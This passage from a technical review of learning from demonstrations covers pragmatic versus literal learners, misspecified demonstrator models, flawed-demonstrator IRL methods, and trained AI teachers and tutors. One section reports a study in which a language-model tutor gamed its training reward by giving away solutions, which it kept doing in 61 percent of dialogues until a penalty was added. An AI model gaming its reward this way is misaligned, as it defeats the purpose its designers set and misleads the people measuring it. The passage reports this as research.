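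In the simulation, the pragmatic learner was still ahead of the literal one even at 90 percent. A mixture of teachers and greedy players therefore explains about ten points of the pragmatic learner's lost accuracy, but not why it lost its entire lead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

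### Estimating how much someone is teaching

A person might also switch between teaching and collecting reward within a single demonstration. Milli and Dragan modelled this by having the demonstrator follow the pedagogical model with probability α at each step and the greedy model otherwise. The best-fitting value for the Show group was α = 0.5, but the values for individuals varied widely and tended to cluster in two groups. In simulations, the pragmatic learner was 97 percent accurate when everyone had an α of 0.5, and 90 percent accurate when each person had their own estimated value.

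Even a mixture with α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted people's behavior far better than either pure model, probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took. Mixing in 1 percent of the other model gives every step at least a hundredth of the probability that the other model assigns it.

When Milli and Dragan had the pragmatic learner model the demonstrator with this mixture, it inferred the Show group's rewards no more accurately than before. They say that estimating how much each person teaches makes no difference, although the results they plot use the same α for everyone.

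### Better predictions, worse inferences

A better model of the demonstrator's behaviour can make a learner's inferences worse. Milli and Dragan show this with two reward functions, A and B, three possible behaviours, and nine observations. The last two columns give the probability of each behaviour under two models of the demonstrator.

| Reward function | Behaviour | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
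|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | y | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | y | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | z | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts behaviour better, giving the nine observations a joint probability four times as high as Model 2 does. For a learner, though, behaviour x always reveals A and behaviour z always reveals B, whichever model it uses. Only y is ambiguous. If the learner considers A and B equally likely beforehand, Model 1 leaves it at even odds after y. It then gives the correct reward function a probability of 1/2 in all three of these cases, for a product of 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3 after y, for a product of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many. That would make the product 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the data support the claim.)

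The example depends on the learner's mistaken starting belief that A and B are equally likely. B is twice as common in the data, and Model 2's error happens to compensate. With the correct starting odds, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. Even without this mistake, a model can gain predictive accuracy from habits unrelated to the reward, such as which side of the pavement people prefer, while being slightly worse at predicting when they step on the grass. In their Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues scored eight models of the human builder on prediction and, separately, on how good an assistant each one produced.

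Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for tasks with continuous actions, a demonstrator can differ from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a demonstrator who deviates at exactly the actions in the learner's data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

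Their second theorem is more encouraging. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̃ the learner's estimate. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the weights, then

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour),

where c measures how strongly the function curves. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Greedy behaviour often satisfies this. A teacher who follows an agreed code might not, because the code could use one action for both very low and very high rewards.

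Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But the theorem shows only that a better model lowers an upper bound on the error. The error itself can still rise while staying below that bound, as in the nine observations. In their experiments, which included human demonstrations of a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward.

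### When the demonstrator teaches anyway

A test by Malik and colleagues seems to favour teaching much more clearly. In their cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes, they combined four kinds of simulated person with four learners, each expecting one of those kinds. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

| Person's behaviour | Learner expects perfect teacher | Learner expects noisy teacher | Learner expects perfect greedy person | Learner expects noisy greedy person | Average |
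|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Perfect greedy person | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Noisy greedy person | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The four learners' average success rate stayed above 90 percent when the person taught, even with noise, but fell to about 70 or 40 percent when the person was greedy. A follow-up with more kinds of noise, and with people who irrationally preferred waiting, showed the same pattern. The preference for waiting made this a demanding test because waiting can be a signal in this game.

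These averages measure the benefit of having a person who teaches, not the benefit of a learner that expects to be taught. Averaged over the four kinds of person, the first three learners each succeeded about 76 or 77 percent of the time, and the fourth 66 percent. With a perfect teacher, the literal learner that expected a perfect greedy person did as well as either pragmatic learner. The literal learner that expected noise did worse with teachers but was the best of the four with noisy greedy people.

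In the third row, a pragmatic learner scored 74 percent, higher than the 70 percent scored by the literal learner with the correct model. The third inequality rules this out for exact best responses, so the difference is probably sampling noise.

The test is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's case for literal learners. It also supports their suggestion that designers should perhaps put less effort into making robots expect teaching and more into making them easy for people to teach.

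### How much control the person has

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply directly to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic learner responds more strongly to what a person does, so the person has more control over the outcome even if the learner's model is inaccurate.

In the block-building game, a literal learner that starts below the one-third threshold builds the tall shape whatever the person does. A fully pragmatic learner always adds its own block at the side, so the person's placement determines the shape.

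The person benefits from this control only if they know about it. A greedy person who wants the tall shape sees no difference between the two placements, so they put the block at the side half the time, which now produces the wrong shape.

| Person wants | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner, greedy person | Pragmatic learner, teaching person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tall shape | 2 | 1 | 2 |

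Suppose the learner starts out assigning a probability of 0.2 to a person wanting the low shape. If 20 percent of people do in fact want it, a literal learner earns 1.6 on average with greedy people and a pragmatic learner earns 1.2, which matches the ranking. But if half of people want the low shape, the literal learner earns 1.0 and the pragmatic learner earns 1.5. With greedy people, the pragmatic learner earns more than the literal learner whenever more than a third of them want the low shape.

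The reply is therefore strongest when the learner starts out badly wrong about what people want. It exposes a risk that the ranking leaves out, but it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's proof. The third inequality requires the literal learner to be a best response to a greedy demonstrator, and a literal learner with the wrong starting belief no longer is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated what a person could achieve with a pragmatic learner in games where signals didn't reduce the reward, whereas Milli and Dragan measured what learners inferred from people's actual actions. The 2026 study didn't test whether real people would discover and use the extra control.

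### Recognising a lesson

A learner that could tell a lesson from ordinary behaviour wouldn't have to assume in advance which one it was seeing. People can do this to some extent. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022), participants watched a moving dot that represented someone walking, and judged whether the person was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (a correlation of 0.80). Repeating a movement also made it seem more communicative.

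When Royka and colleagues added physical barriers that explained the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. People seem to look for a lesson when they can't find an ordinary reason for a movement.

By that standard, a learner would easily recognise a teacher who steps back and forth between two safe tiles. A detour through a second region of high reward would be much harder to recognise as teaching, because the reward is an ordinary reason to go there.

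### Learners built for flawed demonstrators

Many newer methods assume that demonstrators behave suboptimally but don't model why. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, which can have serious consequences. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a flawed demonstrator as noisily rational did more damage than the differences between human flaws did.

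In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator two parameters. One is a bias that makes the person's apparent reward function differ from the shared one, and the other is how precisely the person chooses good actions. The learner estimates both along with the shared reward and gives more weight to precise demonstrators. In simulated gridworlds, this improved the learner's performance by an average of 30.3 percent over maximum-entropy IRL.

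Suppose five demonstrators are in the eleven-cell corridor, where cell 1 gives 1 per step and cell 9 gives 0.8. Four walk straight to cell 1, and the fifth detours through cell 9. The method can attribute the detour to carelessness or a personal bias towards cell 9, so its estimate of the shared reward may miss much of what the detour was meant to teach. If all five made the same detour, the shared reward would be a simpler explanation. But the method isn't guaranteed to find the true reward, because different combinations of shared reward and personal bias can explain the same behaviour.

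Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that if ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats every demonstrator as an expert, the policy it produces earns only as much as the average demonstrator. If the teacher takes a detour in the corridor, such a policy would earn 9.8 from the same start instead of the 17 available. To benefit from the demonstration, the learner has to plan the best path for the reward it inferred instead of copying the teacher's pattern of visits.

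*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in discarding what looks like bad behaviour. Its method treats each person's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal steps, estimates the share that are optimal, and scores each state-action pair by how likely it is to be optimal. The learner then trains to get high scores. On simulated control tasks, this worked well even when only 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's steps were optimal. The method would probably score the walk to cell 9 as suboptimal, so the learner would probably learn to avoid it. That is fine if the learner always starts in the middle of the corridor, but a learner that starts beside cell 9 needs the discarded information.

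*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can make better use of a detour. The designer specifies an upper limit ε on the reward each demonstrator loses, and the learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within the limit. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

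These demonstrators made mistakes out of ignorance, but the same test applies to someone who gives up reward on purpose. Suppose the learner in the corridor knows that cell 1 is worth 1 per step and wants to find the value x of cell 9. The detour earns 9 + x. The best path earns 17 if x is at most 1, and 17x if x is larger. The learner can then rule out any x for which the detour's loss, compared with the best path, exceeds the limit.

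| Stated limit ε | Values of x that remain |
|---|---|
| Below 7 | none |
| 7.1 | 0.9 to 1.006 |
| 7.2 | 0.8 to 1.013 |
| 8 | 0 to 1.063 |

A greedy demonstration with a limit of zero on lost reward would show only that x is at most 1. The learner can infer far more from the detour if it also knows that the teacher lost no more than 7.2. If it knows only that the teacher lost no more than 8, which is also true, it learns almost nothing from the detour.

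If nobody knows the limit, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and gradually tightening it while checking how well the learner performs. When the demonstrator is teaching, this could go wrong without an obvious warning, because at any limit from 7 up to just under 7.2, the learner still finds values that fit the detour, but they exclude the true value of 0.8.

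## Teaching behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the simulated teachers described so far planned with an exact model of how the learner would respond. In larger tasks nobody can compute such a plan, so researchers train the agents by trial and error. A demonstrator can learn to teach this way only if training changes its behaviour. If researchers train only the learner, it may get good at interpreting the demonstrator, but the demonstrator will never switch to a clearer action.

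### Signals from shared reward alone

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a demonstrator and a learner together and rewarded neither for teaching. The two agents played on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds, and only the demonstrator knew which kind to collect. They moved at the same time for ten steps. Whenever either picked up an object, both gained 1 if it was the right kind and lost 1 if it wasn't. The right kind changed from game to game, so the learner had to work it out each time by watching.

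The table shows the average shared reward on layouts that the agents had not seen in training.

| Players | Demonstrator moves freely | Each demonstrator move loses 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Pair, learner has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Pair | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Pair, learner also sees the right kind | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving reduced the reward, the demonstrator left most of the collecting to the learner, which brought in 3.2 of the 3.6. In one game, the learner inferred which kind to collect when the demonstrator stood still, much as waiting can signal a sandwich in the cooking game.

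These scores don't prove that the demonstrator taught, because a greedy demonstrator also reveals the right kind when it picks up its first object, and Woodward and colleagues did not train a learner with a greedy demonstrator for comparison. A smaller game gives clearer evidence. It had a single object, each agent saw only the squares next to it, and each move by the demonstrator reduced the reward by 0.1. In half the games the learner knew whether to collect the object, but the demonstrator couldn't tell which games these were. A learner that didn't know moved into the demonstrator's view, which worked as a question. The demonstrator then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step towards the object only if the learner should collect it.

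On average, the learner earned 0.5 in this game and the demonstrator lost 0.1. If the demonstrator had never moved, the learner would have earned only about 0.25, because an object of unknown kind is as likely to be worth −1 as +1. The demonstrator therefore gave up about 0.1 to raise the learner's reward by about 0.25. The agents found this trade-off, the same one as in the office-supplies game, by trial and error.

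Woodward and colleagues also had ten people play the demonstrator in a version of the game where the agents saw images of fruit. People scored 4.2 with a trained learner and 3.8 alone, while trained demonstrators scored 4.6 with the same learners. In 12 percent of the games with people, the learner collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, people averaged 4.7. So the learners could usually interpret a demonstrator they had not trained with. Nobody tested whether people could interpret the trained demonstrators' signals.

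Some of those signals were probably private to the pair of agents that trained together. In one version of the game, the two agents in a pair tended to make the same first move, but its direction varied between training runs. The researchers expected this to make agents from different runs less compatible, and suggested training each learner with many partners.

*s3* (2026) compared shared and individual rewards in swarms where each agent holds a number that helps only its teammates. With a shared reward, about 80 percent of swarms ended up using one broadcast per agent. Early in training, the few swarms that already did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than swarms that used direct messages. When each agent was rewarded only for its own answer, the agents stopped sharing because each did better by waiting for the others. This is good evidence that shared reward can sustain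 informative behaviour, although a broadcast is an explicit message rather than a demonstration.

However, agents that share a reward don't necessarily interpret their signals in the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes agents that learn to coordinate despite such differences. They always receive the same reward but act in separate environments.

### A bonus for being clear

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) rewarded teaching directly. Their simulated robots arranged three blocks into any of 35 configurations. In one example, the green and red blocks are close together, the blue block is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. The teacher can make this goal clear by moving green to blue. If it moves blue to green instead, the goal might equally be to have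 blue next to red.

An agent infers the goal from a path by applying Bayes' rule, with its own policy as the model of the other agent. The pedagogical teacher trained alone. Each time it reached its goal, it received a bonus of 1 if this inference recovered the goal from its own path, in addition to a task reward of up to 3. In 500 situations drawn from a list of easily confused goals, the pedagogical teacher produced the same result for two different goals 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a greedy teacher.

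The paper's "pragmatic" learner gets the same bonus for its own paths, so it learns to act clearly. It interprets others by what it would do itself, so it comes to expect clear actions from them too, without reasoning about the teacher's intentions. The table shows how often each learner inferred the right goal.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
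| Greedy, literal | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Greedy, pragmatic | 61% | 76% | 76% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 79% | 80% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 82% | 85% |

With 100 demonstrations, the pragmatic learner was twice as accurate as the literal one even when the teacher was greedy. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the literal learner here wasn't a best response, because it interpreted demonstrations using its own half-trained policy. It also kept only the demonstrations whose goals it had guessed correctly, so early mistakes left it with less to learn from. With 1,000 demonstrations, the two learners were almost equally accurate with a greedy teacher, and the literal learner with a pedagogical teacher was more accurate than the pragmatic learner with a greedy one, as the ranking predicts.

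The pedagogical teacher had no model of the particular learner, yet it helped both kinds of learner, so its demonstrations didn't depend on a private code. But the learners had the same network design as the teacher, and the researchers didn't test people. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also report that the size of the bonus made no difference. This is probably because a clear demonstration was about as easy as an ambiguous one. If so, the experiment doesn't show how much reward a trained teacher would give up to be clear.

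### Better players and better partners

Someone who performs well alone may still be hard to help. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this with simulated people who were still learning what they liked. Their game lasts 50 rounds and has four slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. In each round the person requests an arm, and an assistant decides which arm to pull. The person sees whether it pays out, but the assistant sees only the requests.

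One simple strategy is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the person requests the same arm after a win and a different one after a loss. A person playing alone does badly with it because they keep returning to poor arms. But an assistant can infer from each request whether the previous round was a win or a loss. The assistant then knows everything the person knows, and Chan and colleagues proved that it can do as well as the best possible solo player.

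In simulation, a trained assistant reduced this strategy's regret by 3.75, to 3.5. The best solo strategy, the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2, but an assistant trained to help a Gittins player raised that regret by 0.71, to about 3.9. Gittins therefore had higher regret than the other strategy with an assistant, despite having lower regret alone. The assistant raised regret because its training was imperfect; an ideal assistant would have followed the Gittins player's requests. Across the strategies tested, assisted regret was lower when a person's first five requests carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

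The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the person being able to make requests without giving up reward. When the researchers changed the game so that the person's choices always took effect, the strategy became less attractive, because informing the assistant now meant pulling poor arms. The advantage also depends on the assistant's model of the person. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best arm and chose it, apart from occasional slips, lowered the win-stay, lose-shift player's reward by 1.97.

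None of these simulated people learned to teach, because their strategies were fixed. Win-stay, lose-shift just happens to be informative. The study shows that a person can help an assistant in ways their solo score doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that people would discover an informative strategy themselves.

### Large games with a fixed person

The largest assistance game to date, the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, also has a fixed demonstrator. They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but these built at most 7 percent of the structure. The shared reward also depended on the builder's actions, so it was a noisy measure of the assistant's own choices. Most of the assistant's early guesses were also wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the builder's next actions,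 then uses these predictions to search for a good move. Its assistant built 27 percent of the structure.

In a study, real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. Real players can therefore teach it, even though the simulated builder never learned to teach.

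The simulated builder may still have copied some teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues based it on 18 sessions in which five people built houses. A human helper took part in half of the sessions. A model trained only on the solo sessions predicted people's actions in the assisted sessions slightly worse than one trained on the assisted sessions. People therefore behaved a little differently with a helper, though not necessarily to inform them. The builder could not adapt any teaching it had copied to what was unclear to the new assistant.

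The paper's formal model also makes the builder's action depend only on the current state and the goal. It cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal builder needs only these two, but their result also includes the assistant's belief. A builder that doesn't take this belief into account can't stop explaining once the assistant has understood.

Training both players at this scale would probably be much harder. Even on Woodward and colleagues' small grid with images, 64 percent of training runs failed with the more stable of their two methods.

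Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how both players could learn in their simplified game. The demonstrator's algorithm repeatedly computes a good policy for both players and follows its own half. The learner runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the demonstrator might take. The demonstrator must change its policy only rarely, and the learner must adapt quickly when it does. The learner needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives, so it could learn the signals of an unfamiliar demonstrator. But people are unlikely to follow the demonstrator's algorithm.

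Other recent assistants reduce the need for teaching. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant learns when to ask a question, while the user model stays fixed during training. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states, so it doesn't have to infer the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar aim to coding assistants, and participants in its 18-person study preferred the resulting assistant 78 percent of the time.

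### Language models as teachers

Research on language models has mostly taken the opposite approach to AssistanceZero, training the teacher and keeping the student fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that training a model to solve hard problems doesn't train it to write explanations that students can learn from. The alternative is to reward the teacher for its effect on a student. *WST* (2025) gives a teacher model a positive reward only if its instructions improve a student's performance. *UCO* (2025) also rewards the teacher for reducing a student's uncertainty, much like a bonus teacher.

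Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, designed a reward for mathematics tutors that depends on what the student can do afterwards. If a student model solves a fraction p of attempts before the lesson and q after it, the gain is

(q − p) / (1 − p).

An improvement from 40 to 70 percent counts as 0.5. Earlier tutors received a reward when the student solved the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the easiest way to earn it was to state the answer. Macina and colleagues tested the student on a variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so the student could use only its own notes.

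This removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but the tutor still did so in 61 percent of dialogues, with the same measured gain. Giving it away didn't reduce the tutor's reward, so training didn't eliminate the behaviour. The researchers therefore added a penalty for giving away the solution or making false statements. The tutor's restraint comes partly from this penalty, not just from the student's success.

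Other changes did come from rewarding the outcome. The trained tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although the reward didn't include a term for this. It also stopped gradually withdrawing support, because that technique helps only over several problems and each training dialogue covered just one. Similarly, a partner in an assistance game has no incentive to teach in ways that help only after the game ends.

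In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to adapt to different students. Each simulated student accepted only one kind of help, such as a worked step or a comparison of two approaches, except for one student with no preference. If the teacher offered the wrong kind, the student replied with a scripted request for the right one. No student accepted an instruction that revealed the final answer. The teacher's main reward was the student's improvement on the problem.

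| Teacher | Students' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Untrained model | 48.6% |
| Trained with students without preferences | 52.0% |
| Trained with four kinds of student | 69.0% |

With three kinds of student that the teacher had not met in training, average accuracy rose from 47.9 percent with the untrained model to 65.1 percent with the trained one. However, these students used the same underlying model as the original ones and stated their preferences in words, so they were much easier to adapt to than strangers would be. Xu and colleagues also asked human teachers to compare responses, and the teachers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 79.6 percent of the time. They were judging teaching style, and the study did not measure whether human students learned more.
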